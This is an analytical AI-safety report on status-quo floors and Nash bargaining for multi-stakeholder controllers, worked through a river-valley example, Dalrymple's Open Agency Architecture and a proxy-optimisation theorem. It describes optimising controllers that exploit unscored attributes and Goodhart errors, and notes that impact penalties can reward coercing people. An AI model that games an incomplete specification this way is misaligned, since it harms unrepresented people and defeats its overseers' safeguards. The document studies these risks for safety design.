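# What a status-quo floor leaves unprotected when stakeholder preferences are modelled wrongly

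## How a status-quo floor works and what it cannot see

A status-quo floor is a safety rule for an automated system that acts for several people or groups. It forbids plans that would leave any of them worse off than if the system had done nothing. The rule comes from bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties share the gains from working together. Related ideas appear in designs for safe AI. Davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* pairs a bargaining solver with a review in which stakeholders see the proposed policy beside the status-quo trajectory.

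This report calls the system the controller. Its stakeholders are the people, groups or states whose preferences it models. They are also called seated parties, because being modelled amounts to having a seat at the bargaining table. The controller has no direct access to what a stakeholder wants, so it uses a preference model, a function that takes a plan or its predicted outcome and returns a number. An engineer can write this function by hand, or a program can fit it to data such as people's choices between pairs of options. A fitted function is called a learned reward model. For stakeholder i, u_i(p) is how good plan p really is, and û_i(p) is the model's score, where the hat marks an estimate. Much of the trouble with floors comes from the difference between these two values.

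### The rule

Let s be the status quo, meaning the course of events without the controller's intervention. The floor admits a plan p only if

û_i(p) ≥ û_i(s) for every seated party i.

The rule measures gains and losses from the outcome s, the baseline. Bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point because it is what the parties get when talks fail. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) has the same condition for any number of parties. Each party has a fallback utility, and the bargaining problem needs at least one feasible option that gives every party its fallback or better. A controller that is free to do nothing always has such an option, since s itself gives every party its fallback.

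The floor may leave many plans standing, so the controller needs a second rule to choose among them. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which takes the plan with the largest product of gains:

maximise (û_1(p) − û_1(s)) × (û_2(p) − û_2(s)) × … × (û_n(p) − û_n(s)).

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) showed that only the product rule meets three conditions for a settlement between two people who can cooperate in more than one way. He set each person's utility at zero if they don't cooperate. The first condition is that no other option is better for both people. The second is that they gain equally if their positions are symmetric. The third is that if they would pick a settlement from a large set of options, they still pick it when some of the options they passed over are removed.

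To prove this, we first rescale the two utilities so that the option with the largest product sits at (1, 1). The set of options is convex because the two parties can agree to toss a coin between any pair of options, so no option has utilities that sum to more than 2. We can then draw a symmetric square around all the options, with one side along the line where the utilities sum to 2. Within the square, the first two conditions require the choice to be (1, 1). The third condition keeps that choice the same when we shrink the square back to the real options.

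In Nash's example, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale. The product of these gains, 60, is the largest that any deal allows.

The other candidate is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that meets a set target instead of seeking the best-scoring one. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, described a decision-maker who forms an aspiration about how good an option to look for and chooses the first one that meets it. Simon meant this as an account of how people in firms decide. Others have taken it up as advice. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, assess a variant called robust satisficing as a norm for policy decisions under deep uncertainty. A controller can stop at the first acceptable plan, as in Simon's account, or gather several acceptable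 plans and draw one at random. If the target is a gain of zero for everyone, satisficing is the same as using the floor alone.

Simon also pointed out that a decision-maker can find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory choice for a more realistic one. A controller that maximises the Nash product over preference models does the first. But a controller that satisfices over the same models still works with the simplified world and only optimises less strongly.

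### A water controller

Suppose a controller runs the pumps and canals of a river valley for two seated parties, the farms and a city. It has three plans, and the preference models give these gains over the status quo:

| Plan | Farms | City | Passes the floor? | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | yes | 9 |
| B | 5 | 4 | yes | 20 |
| C | 7 | −1 | no | not considered |

The floor removes C, and B beats A by 20 to 9 on Nash's product. B scores higher than A in both parties' models, so it would win under almost any sensible rule, and what follows does not depend on the choice of Nash's product.

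The table already shows much of the floor's appeal. C offers the farms the largest gain available to anyone, but the floor rules it out because the city would lose one point. Plans that change a great deal tend to hurt somebody, so the floor tends to exclude ambitious plans. A plan can also meet the floor completely. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want safety specifications to have this property because it relieves the pressure to optimise. Maximising the Nash product on top of the floor brings that pressure back, since a higher product always counts as better.

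The floor also gives each party a reason to join. If the scores are right, a city will do at least as well with the controller as without it, so it loses nothing by consenting, however much the farms get.

Nobody has to decide whether a point for the farms is worth as much as a point for the city, because Nash's utilities have no common unit. With the baseline at zero, each person's scale is fixed only up to multiplication by a positive number. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) lists among Nash's axioms that stretching or shifting one agent's scale leaves the solution unchanged. If every farm score in the valley is multiplied by ten, the products become 90 for A and 200 for B, and B still wins. A controller that added up gains, with no floor, would pick B on the original scores, where the totals are 6 for A, 9 for B and 6 for C. After the rescaling the totals are 33,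 54 and 69, so it would pick C, though only the units have changed.

These advantages depend on the choice of baseline. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the disagreement point as a fallback that the designer must specify and usually leaves implicit. The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the designer used a breakdown of the water system as the baseline, with the city 20 points worse off than it is today and the farms no worse off. The city's gains from the three plans would become 23, 24 and 19. All three plans would then pass the floor, the products would be 69, 120 and 133, and the controller would carry out C, which leaves the city worse off than it is today.

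A drawback of setting the baseline at today's conditions is that anyone who likes those conditions can block almost any change. In a comment on *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025), a reader who had implemented Nash bargaining among rival moral outlooks reported that the results were very sensitive to the default. When the default gave each outlook its own share of the budget to spend freely, no good compromise was possible because everyone preferred the default to any adjustment.

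### Three ways for harm to get through

Nash assumed that each bargainer accurately compares their own desires and fully knows the other's tastes. His model also had only two people, so a deal could not hurt a third. Neither assumption holds for a controller in the world. Baum (2020), writing about AI that would act on the aggregate views of society, divides the designer's decisions into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). The floor and the Nash product are aggregation decisions. The failures below come from measurement and standing, so a better way of combining scores does not repair them.

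An **omitted attribute** is a feature of the world that matters to someone but appears in no preference model. Simon saw a mild case in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two agencies jointly ran the city's playgrounds and kept disagreeing over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play with adult guidance. Neither had a measure that tied spending to the overall goal. Simon observed that people in this position generally judge decisions by subordinate goals they can connect to actions. Preference models are prone to the same substitution, since engineers tend to score what they can measure.

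Suppose a stakeholder's real utility from plan p is û_i(p) + w·a(p), where a is the omitted attribute and w is its weight. The real gain from choosing p over the status quo s is then the measured gain plus w·(a(p) − a(s)). The floor guarantees that the measured gain is not negative, but it puts no limit on the second term.

**A wrong score** arises when the model covers the relevant feature but scores it incorrectly for the plan in question. Here û_i(p) = u_i(p) + e_i(p), where the error e_i varies from plan to plan. The model has to be accurate on the plans that the controller's search turns up. These may be very different from the plans the designers had in mind, so accuracy on average, or on the plans they tested, is not enough. The omitted attribute could be included in e_i algebraically, but the two problems need different remedies. Asking the city more questions about its water supply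 can correct a bad estimate of that supply, but it will not reveal an attribute that nobody thought to ask about.

**An omitted party** is someone the plan affects who has no preference model in the bargain. There is no û_i for them, so there is no inequality for a plan to violate. One proposed remedy is to simulate a negotiation that includes absent parties. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for this that first lists everyone involved in a situation, then treats them all as present even if the story places them elsewhere. This helps parties who are absent from the talks, but not those missing from the list.

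Formal verification does not close these gaps by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model, which predicts what a system's actions will do, to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification". If the specification is a floor over two preference models, effects that neither model scores fall outside this requirement, so a valid proof that the plan respects the floor could omit them entirely.

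### What plan B does to the valley

Plan B gets its extra water by pumping groundwater. Neither preference model has a term for the aquifer, which loses 1 unit under A and 8 under B. The river also flows into another country, which is not represented and, on its own scale, loses nothing under A and 6 points under B. The controller still picks B, which scores 20 to A's 9, because its calculation leaves out the losses to the aquifer and the downstream country.

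Suppose each unit of lost groundwater takes w points from the farms, through deeper wells and dry years later. Their true gain is then 3 − w under A and 5 − 8w under B. B leaves the farms worse off than the status quo once w exceeds 0.625, but A remains acceptable to them up to w = 3. Between those values, the same floor with a complete model would have blocked B and allowed A. Maximising the Nash product with that model would have selected A instead of B once w exceeded about 0.38.

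Including the downstream country in the bargaining also rules out B, which now falls 6 points below the floor. But A leaves that country exactly at its baseline, so the product is 3 × 3 × 0 = 0, the same as for doing nothing. The controller therefore has no basis for choosing A over the status quo. Nash avoided this problem by considering only cases in which both bargainers could gain. A designer who includes a party that can at best match its baseline needs a tie-breaking rule, or a plan that leaves that party better off.

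Suppose a satisficer controls the original valley, with the aquifer and the country downstream still unscored, and its target is a gain of 2 for each seated party. A and B both pass, so a controller that draws evenly between them carries out B half the time instead of always. The expected loss falls from 8 to 4.5 units for the aquifer and from 6 to 3 for the country downstream. The controller needs no information about groundwater or borders to achieve this. The method's main attraction is therefore that it offers some protection against harms that nobody has thought of.

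For the same reason, the lottery would avoid B just as often if B were harmless. It also lowers the seated parties' expected gains, from 5 to 4 for the farms and from 4 to 3.5 for the city. The odds of harm depend on which plans are in the pool. With nine plans like B and one like A, an even draw picks a harmful plan 90% of the time. If the target rises to 4, only B qualifies, so the satisficer picks B, as the maximiser did. Even with the original target and only A and B in the pool, a controller that draws afresh each season has about a one in a thousand chance of avoiding B for ten seasons. If one season of heavy pumping is enough to do permanent damage, the damage is almost certain to happen in that time.

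Finally, leaving aside the aquifer and the neighbour, suppose that the city's 4 under plan B was a modelling error and the true figure is −1, perhaps because the model's data came from wet years. B is then no better for the city than C, the plan that the floor rejected. The controller still computes a product of 20 and carries out B, so the city ends up below its floor even though it is a seated party with a model and a guarantee. Choosing between A and B at random, with equal probability, would again halve the chance of this. A safety margin would not help much, because one wide enough to absorb a 5-point error would also rule out A and leave only the status quo.

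The opposite mistake would have done less damage. If the model had scored a true 4 as −1, the floor would have discarded B and the valley would have chosen A, missing an opportunity but leaving nobody below the baseline. Errors that make a plan look worse tend to remove it from consideration, while errors that make it look better help it pass the floor and rise in the ranking. The more plans a controller searches, the more chances it has to find one whose score is much too high. This tendency is called Goodhart pressure, and it is strongest for a controller that always picks the plan with the top score.

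## The Open Agency Architecture and its bargaining solver

The Open Agency Architecture, published in 2022 by David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), is a plan for a very powerful controller that many stakeholders could agree to run. He wanted an AI system that could end the acute risk period, the years in which somebody might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe, without creating risks worse than the status quo. Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) that the name comes from the system working more like an international agency, with many people and programs doing separate jobs, than like a single agent.

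Dalrymple has since marked the 2022 post as largely outdated by *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for a research programme he directed at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The post still has more detail than the thesis on how stakeholders' wishes would turn into a plan.

### From wishes to a chosen policy

Representatives of the stakeholders, with help from an AI service, first set an agenda of the principles and outcomes they will negotiate about. Other AI services help scientists write a formal world model that people can review piece by piece. Services called elicitors then help stakeholders express their wishes in the language of that model. davidad would rely mainly on dialogue to learn preferences, whereas some rival designs infer them from behaviour, and would keep the results in a form that people can read. When the world model changes, the preference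 models need revising too, so a version-control system like the ones programmers use tracks the edits.

Some elicitors look for trajectories (whole courses of events) that satisfy every preference recorded so far but that people would strongly disapprove of. This search is the plan's main defence against omitted attributes. In the river valley, such an elicitor could show the farmers a future in which they and the city both score well but the wells run dry. A farmer's objection would reveal a gap in the preference model. But the method needs someone who recognises the harm and cares about it. If the elicitors consult only the farms and the city, they may never learn that the country downstream is losing its river.

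In Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), human feedback on simulated outcomes serves only to uncover forgotten safety properties, and the planner never optimises for it. A planner that optimised for this feedback would tend to find outcomes that look good to people but aren't good.

The bargaining solver then calculates each stakeholder's utility from each candidate policy, which is a rule for what the system does in every situation. It selects a bargaining solution that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. If the solution involves a lottery, the random numbers come from a public source that anyone can check.

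Pareto optimality does not guarantee each stakeholder a floor. In the valley, plan C gives the farms 7 and the city −1, and it is Pareto-optimal because no other plan gives the farms as much. Whether the solver would reject C depends on its bargaining rule and its baseline, and the 2022 post specifies neither.

Finally, the stakeholders compare the chosen policy with the status-quo trajectory and decide whether to deploy it. Davidad suggests a weighted majority vote, or any procedure that a weighted majority prefers to voting. A stakeholder who expects to lose can vote against the policy but can't block it alone. If the farms held 60% of the votes, they could approve plan C over the city's objection.

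The post comes closest to a floor in its answers to likely questions, where davidad describes a formal property that would limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones. His example is that everyone has the resources for at least their previous standard of living. Unlike the floor over preference models, this one would cover people who are not represented in the bargaining, and it would protect only resources, whatever else people care about.

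### Specifying the absence of catastrophe

That example is part of the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that people can find a set of understandable features of the world's trajectory such that, if all of them stay near 0, humanity is very likely to be safe from existential catastrophe, and that known science is enough to keep them there with high probability. Dalrymple's analogy, as Kolly and Segerie report it, is that you can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music.

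In the 2023 list, Dalrymple therefore proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of trying to specify everything people value. The system would give people more time to work on that harder problem.

This makes some omissions harmless. Suppose nobody writes down the value of music. A controller that maximises a list of other values may sacrifice music for a small gain in any of them, but one that only has to keep the catastrophe features at 0 has no reason to do so once they reach 0. People can go on making music themselves, and the omission at most delays their getting help with it.

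Cancer is a similar case. Dalrymple hopes to define many harms as violations of boundaries, using Markov blankets, which are statistical borders that everything passing between a system and its surroundings must cross. Cancer develops inside a person's boundary, so he told Kolly and Segerie that the system probably could not be used to stop people dying of it, though it could guard against violence and pandemics. The omission would deny people with cancer a benefit but would not make them sicker.

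Leaving something out of the model does harm when the plan uses that thing up. Plan B supplies clean water, one of Dalrymple's examples of a limited task, by draining an aquifer. If the loss falls short of a catastrophe, the catastrophe features stay at 0 under both plans, so they give no reason to prefer plan A.

A time limit can also leave later harms unprotected. Dalrymple would give the system a shutdown timer and score nothing that happens after it expires. The system then has no incentive to resist being switched off. But it also has no incentive to avoid later harm, such as wells running dry in ten years' time, unless the specification scores the water level at shutdown. The right length for the timer is unclear. In the 2022 post, Dalrymple suggests that the founding coalition might choose some number of decades. Kolly and Segerie describe him as optimistic about finding features that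 ensure safety for a few weeks, but think it could be risky to rely on a partial solution for decades.

The list of catastrophes may be incomplete. A commenter on the 2023 list suggested that AI-powered persuasion could leave everyone effectively insane, and doubted that anyone could specify this catastrophe without first specifying human values, because telling a sound moral argument from a manipulative one requires values. The reply was that the superintelligent part of the system would never present moral arguments, only policies with proofs that they meet the specification, and that other parts of the scoring would steer it away from propaganda.

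A proof of this kind is the core of guaranteed safe AI, a family of designs that Dalrymple and colleagues defined in 2024. Such a system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which provides an auditable proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the model. The model has to cover only the effects relevant to the specification, which creates a circular problem for the elicitors. If the specification leaves out groundwater, the modellers may leave it out too, and then no search through the model will find the dry wells. To reveal gaps in the specification, the model has to cover more than the specification requires.

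### The penalty for diverging from the status quo

In the 2023 list, Dalrymple responds directly to harms that nobody has specified by putting several limits on the score that the planner maximises. The score depends on the whole trajectory, including the system's own actions, because otherwise the ends might always justify the means. It also stops rising once the probability of success reaches a cap such as 98%, since a system can always become a little more certain of success by gaining a little more power. Even so, the easiest plan to find might involve control over things unrelated to the task. Dalrymple therefore adds a penalty for any divergence between the world's trajectory and the one it would follow if no powerful AI system acted.

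This is an impact penalty, which researchers have also tried in small simulated worlds. Suppose the valley's controller subtracts λ points from the Nash product for every unit of change in the aquifer. Plan A then scores 9 − λ and plan B scores 20 − 8λ. The controller chooses A once λ exceeds about 1.57, and does nothing once λ exceeds 9. It has to measure the groundwater to apply the penalty, but it doesn't need to know why the groundwater matters.

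Somebody still has to choose λ, and the right choice depends on the units. If every farm score is multiplied by ten, λ must reach about 15.7 for A to win. The Nash product alone doesn't require a common unit, but subtracting a penalty from it does. The penalty is also the same for good and bad changes, so a plan that refilled the aquifer by 8 units would lose as many points as one that drained it by 8.

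Dalrymple also points out that the penalty rewards controlling people. If the status-quo forecast has a farmer planting wheat next spring, a controller can best match the forecast by making sure she plants wheat, since she might otherwise change her mind. To fix this, he proposes giving the world model a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about human decisions. The model then contains a range of possibilities without probabilities, and the planner has to guard against the worst of them. The mathematics comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of planning with sets of possible models.

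The remedy works only if the planner makes a separate comparison for each decision the farmer might have made. If it compares everything with a single forecast that she will plant wheat, leaving her alone looks risky because she may plant barley, and more uncertainty makes coercion look better. With separate comparisons, leaving her alone causes no divergence even in the worst case, whereas forcing her to plant wheat changes the harvest if she would have planted barley.

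A commenter asked Dalrymple how he would define divergence, and how the system could achieve anything without influencing people when every large action has knock-on effects. Another reader replied that the plan already requires worldwide agreement to follow the system's proposals, so the system might not need to persuade anyone, but admitted that this didn't directly answer the question.

### Which baseline?

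Dalrymple's writings compare outcomes with several different baselines, each for its own purpose:

| Source | What is compared | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| davidad, review | The proposed policy as a whole | The status-quo trajectory |
| davidad, safety features in an initial period | The effects of the system's own actions | What would happen without those actions |
| 2023 list, penalty | The state of the world over time | No powerful AI system acts |
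| 2023 list, Nash bargain | Each stakeholder's gain | A random dictator |
| Dalrymple, harm | Injury to a person | The AI does nothing |

None of these is a strict status-quo floor over stakeholders' preferences. The 2023 list includes an obligation to propose plans that are "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", but this is an aim that allows for falling short. To meet it, Dalrymple proposes a Nash bargain whose baseline is the random-dictator policy. On the usual reading, if talks fail, a lottery picks one person and the AI does whatever that person wants.

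Thomas Cederborg had criticised this baseline in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In one version, delegates for every person negotiate, and a random dictator decides if they fail to agree. Cederborg objected that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. A powerful AI would be very good at hurting people, so the others would concede almost anything to avoid the risk of such a person becoming dictator.

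Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the baseline, and gave an example. Suppose 1% of people would create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would give everyone heaven, worth 1 point, an ordinary person's baseline is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That person would therefore do better to accept a deal worth 0, in which the 1% use all the world's resources as they like in return for not creating hell.

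When a commenter raised the same objection to Dalrymple's list, a reply, apparently from Dalrymple, narrowed the proposal so that the random dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements over a world with "no superintelligence". This would rule out hurting heretics, because it would leave them worse off than in that world. The narrowed proposal does have a status-quo floor, with a lottery to decide who picks from the plans that meet it.

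The commenter answered that there might be no such plans. Two hypothetical people, Gregg and Jeff, each believe that heretics must suffer and that an AI which spares them is intolerable. They define heresy differently, and everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. Any improvement in anyone's life is then a loss for Gregg or Jeff, so the floor rules out every improvement. Even perfectly accurate models of their preferences would not solve this.

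Leaving people out of the calculation creates the opposite danger. In the commenter's other example, the only parties are Bob, who wants half of humanity to suffer, and Dave, who wants people's lives to be good on average. The plans that benefit both of them make life much better for one half and much worse for the other. The commenter suggests giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, but calls this idea "very underspecified".

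As in the valley, changing the baseline can reverse the choice even when nobody wishes anyone harm. Suppose one moral outlook is concerned with suffering everywhere and another only with its own surroundings. Compared with the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first outlook and 10 to the second, while option B is worth 4 and 6. Nash's rule multiplies the two values and picks B, by 24 to 20. Suppose the baseline is instead the worst possible world, which is 10,000 points below the status quo for the first outlook and 2 points below it for the second. A is then worth 10,002 and 12, B is worth 10,004 and 8, and A wins by about 120,000 to 80,000. B is still worth 2 points more to the first outlook, but 2 points in 10,000 hardly change the product, so the outlook for which the baseline is much worse loses nearly all its influence over the choice.

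The status quo is a forecast, so choosing it as the baseline still leaves the height of the floor partly open. Dalrymple argued to Kolly and Segerie that governments would join if the plan looked better for everyone than the status quo. By "status quo" he meant a race to build AI that carries a serious risk of existential catastrophe even for the winner. A bleaker forecast lowers the floor, which can let more plans through, as the breakdown baseline did with plan C in the valley.

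### Who gets a seat

Kolly and Segerie list the political bargain among their main criticisms of the plan. They ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations or people from the future, how each would be represented and weighted, and how anyone would work out each one's gains and losses in each scenario. In the same document, Dalrymple cautions that adopting the architecture is not enough, and that its backers must also say something substantive about who gets high bargaining power. He mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities.

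Dalrymple returned to the problem in the 2024 thesis, in which a "gatekeeper" AI checks that other AI systems keep to agreed specifications, with quantitative guarantees. He says there is a substantial risk that a method for making AI obey any specification will work just as well for specifications that are "not adequately informed by all affected stakeholders".

The thesis also contains a rule that could protect people who aren't represented in the bargaining. Its sample specification puts an upper limit on the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The rule needs a definition of injury and a world model that includes the person, but no model of what that person wants. It could protect a villager downstream, but only from injuries included in the definition, so the village might be safe from floods and still lose its fishing.

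### What ARIA funded

In October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals offered £3.4m, out of a programme budget of £59m, for research on how society should govern these systems. It would fund two to six teams for up to 18 months. One suggested topic was how representative groups could deliberate to settle safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk. Another was quantitative bargaining between stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerances are irreconcilable. ARIA planned a £1m second phase to evaluate the effects on society.

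ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists six funded teams, including Aviv Ovadya's on deliberation and Markus Brill's on aggregating safety preferences. Brill's project supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which studies which options a society should consent to. Each voter reports how good every option is and which options are acceptable. The output is a set of permitted options, and a later process picks one. Similarly, a floor determines the options over which the Nash product is maximised.

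If voters accept exactly those options that are at least as good for them as the status quo, a status-quo floor is the same as requiring every voter to accept the outcome. Dong and colleagues focus on weaker requirements. The rule they favour, the approval-weighted veto core, lets a group block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer a large enough share of the options to it. The required share falls as the group grows relative to the number of people who accept the option.

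Suppose 100 people consider ten options, and 20 of them object to one that the other 80 accept. The ratio of objectors to accepters is 20/80, or 25%, so the objectors can block the option if they all prefer more than 75% of the options to it. If they share the same ranking, they can block either of their bottom two options. A single objector against 99 would have to prefer about 99% of the options, which is impossible with only ten. Under this rule Gregg and Jeff could not stop everyone else's progress, but neither could one person facing a serious and genuine loss, whom a floor would protect.

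The paper's data suggest that unanimity is often out of reach. Of the 319 cases in which people judged four AI responses to an ethical prompt, only 175 had a response that everyone accepted. No option was accepted by everyone in any of the nine political elections or the 60 cases about priorities for kidney transplants. All 60 cases built from the Moral Machine, a survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, had such an option, but the researchers generated those acceptances from models of the voters. These figures are only a rough guide to how often a floor would leave a real choice, because the participants were not comparing the options with a status quo.

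Majority rule had the opposite weakness. In 50 of the AI-response cases and 37 of the kidney cases, it permitted an option that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of veto power. The approval-weighted rule never did this, and it never permitted an option that most voters rejected. Both results follow from theorems in the paper. But Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully and take the list of voters as given, so a downstream country left off the list has no veto.

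By then the programme around this work had changed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that AI was advancing faster than he had expected. The programme had planned to fund a team to develop the machine learning for gatekeepers, but he now expected many of those capabilities to arrive anyway. ARIA stopped selecting the team. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who by then directed the programme, reports that the £18m set aside for that work went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient.

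Ammann still wants diverse stakeholder groups to deliberate over acceptable risks and specifications, and quantitative bargaining solutions to combine their preferences. The second thesis adds the case where information about those preferences is partial or uncertain, as it usually is in a preference model. It also keeps the comparison with an AI that does nothing as a way to define harm. The research succeeds if specifications come "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

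The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall. Stakeholders have fewer reasons to disagree about a firewall than about how to manage a river. Ammann's longer list of possible uses includes water operations, energy planning and epidemic policy, where the bargaining problem applies in full.

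## A theorem on what happens to attributes left out of the objective

In the river valley, plan B drained the aquifer because neither preference model included it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that if all the attributes draw on the same limited resources, a controller that fully optimises an incomplete score drives every attribute the score leaves out to its lowest possible level. Their model has one person and no floor, but adding a floor changes the argument very little.

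### The model and its two theorems

The model describes a state of the world, s, by L numbers called attributes, each measuring something the person values. True utility U(s) rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. The person can't write down everything they value, so the controller receives a proxy, a score that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The proxy rises with each of those J attributes.

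A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C reflects the resources used and rises with every attribute, and if each attribute i is at or above its lower bound b_i. The controller starts from the present state and moves through possible states until the proxy reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its route, so their results hold for any optimisation algorithm.

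**Theorem 1.** If the controller settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there.

To prove this, suppose that an unmentioned attribute k is still above b_k at the final state. The controller can lower k slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, which raises the proxy. So the proxy was not yet at its maximum, and the controller would not have settled in that state.

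A status-quo floor doesn't prevent this exchange. If the stakeholders' preference models contain only the mentioned attributes, the exchange raises somebody's score and lowers nobody's. It also raises the Nash product if everyone is already above the floor.

Theorem 1 does not establish whether the person ends up worse off, because gains in the mentioned attributes might outweigh the losses. Theorem 2 depends on a condition called compactness, which means that for any utility level u, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

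**Theorem 2.** Compactness holds if and only if, for any incomplete proxy and any chosen level of true utility, fully optimising the proxy pushes true utility down to that level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The proof from compactness uses the same exchange. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the possible states worth at least u. If k can still fall in that state, the controller can trade some of it for a mentioned attribute and get a higher score. Any state with that higher score must be worth less than u, and full optimisation leads to such states.

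When compactness holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂s_i) ÷ (∂C/∂s_i), which is roughly the utility gained if the controller puts one more unit of resources into that attribute. Under further technical assumptions, compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the lower bounds may be too high for optimisation to do any harm. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y can't fall below 0, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. A controller that starts at (2, 2) and maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0), which raises utility from 4 to about 4.25 even though no beauty is left. Compactness is too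 strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can go wrong under those functions too.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some attribute left out of the objective is above its minimum today, and that every possible state which minimises that attribute is worse than the status quo. By Theorem 1, full optimisation then makes things worse than they are today. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, not a numerical scale. It holds if the world is already fairly well-rounded, so the better things are today in ways the objective leaves out, the more likely full optimisation is to do harm.

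### A recommender with a floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorems with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer's proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality. In their simulation, as the system optimises the proxy, true utility first rises and then falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

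The example has no stakeholders and no floor. The calculation below adds both, so it is not one of the paper's results. Let every lower bound be 0 and the system start at (3, 3, 6, 6), which is worth 18. An advertisers' association scores only revenue, and a users' panel scores only engagement quality. Each has a floor of 3.

| Controller | Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | True utility |
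|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 |
| Maximises the Nash product | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| Satisfices at 5 and 5, good case | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| Satisfices at 5 and 5, bad case | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 10 |
| Maximises the Nash product with the unscored attributes frozen | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 19.5 |

The Nash bargain more than doubles both stakeholders' scores, so both floors hold. Diversity and well-being fall to 0, as Theorem 1 predicts, and true utility falls by almost 4. Actual Balance holds here because the best possible state with no diversity is worth only 17.3, less than the 18 that the system started with. But if the system had started at (3, 3, 3, 3), worth 12, the same bargain would have raised true utility to 14.1. The stakeholders' scores would be identical in the two cases, so nobody could tell from them whether the bargain had done harm.

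A satisficer with a target of 5 and 5 needs only 50 of the 100 units of resources to meet it. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because the controller can stop before it has taken everything from diversity and well-being. It may reach (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. It may also stop at (5, 5, 0, 0), where half the resources are wasted and true utility is lower than under the Nash bargain. Both states meet the target exactly, so the controller's objective doesn't favor either.

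How often the satisficer does harm depends on how it picks. Suppose it gives each stakeholder exactly 5 and draws diversity and well-being evenly from all the combinations the constraint allows. True utility then averages 16, and only about one draw in five reaches 18 or more. A target above about 6.7 for each stakeholder makes the loss unavoidable again, because too few resources remain for any outcome to reach 18.

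A satisficer that avoids needless change does much better. To reach 5 and 5, it has to free 22 units of resources beyond the 10 that were spare at the start, and it can take them from diversity, well-being or both. If it takes no more than that, true utility ends between 19.7 and 20. So most of the danger in this example comes from disturbing diversity and well-being more than the target requires. A maximiser can't avoid the loss like this, because it has a use for every unit it takes.

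### Two remedies and the knowledge they need

The paper's simplest remedy is for the controller to hold each unmentioned attribute at its present level. A proxy that weighs the mentioned attributes correctly then rises and falls exactly with true utility. In the recommender, revenue and engagement can grow only until they have used the 10 spare units, which gives the result in the last row of the table. That result is slightly below 20 because the freeze also rules out good trades, such as giving up a little diversity for a larger gain in revenue.

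The controller has to keep the unmentioned attributes constant, but the designer doesn't need to know how much they matter. Keeping them constant is hard when nobody has listed them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain a challenge. Impact penalties like the one Dalrymple proposed are a practical approximation.

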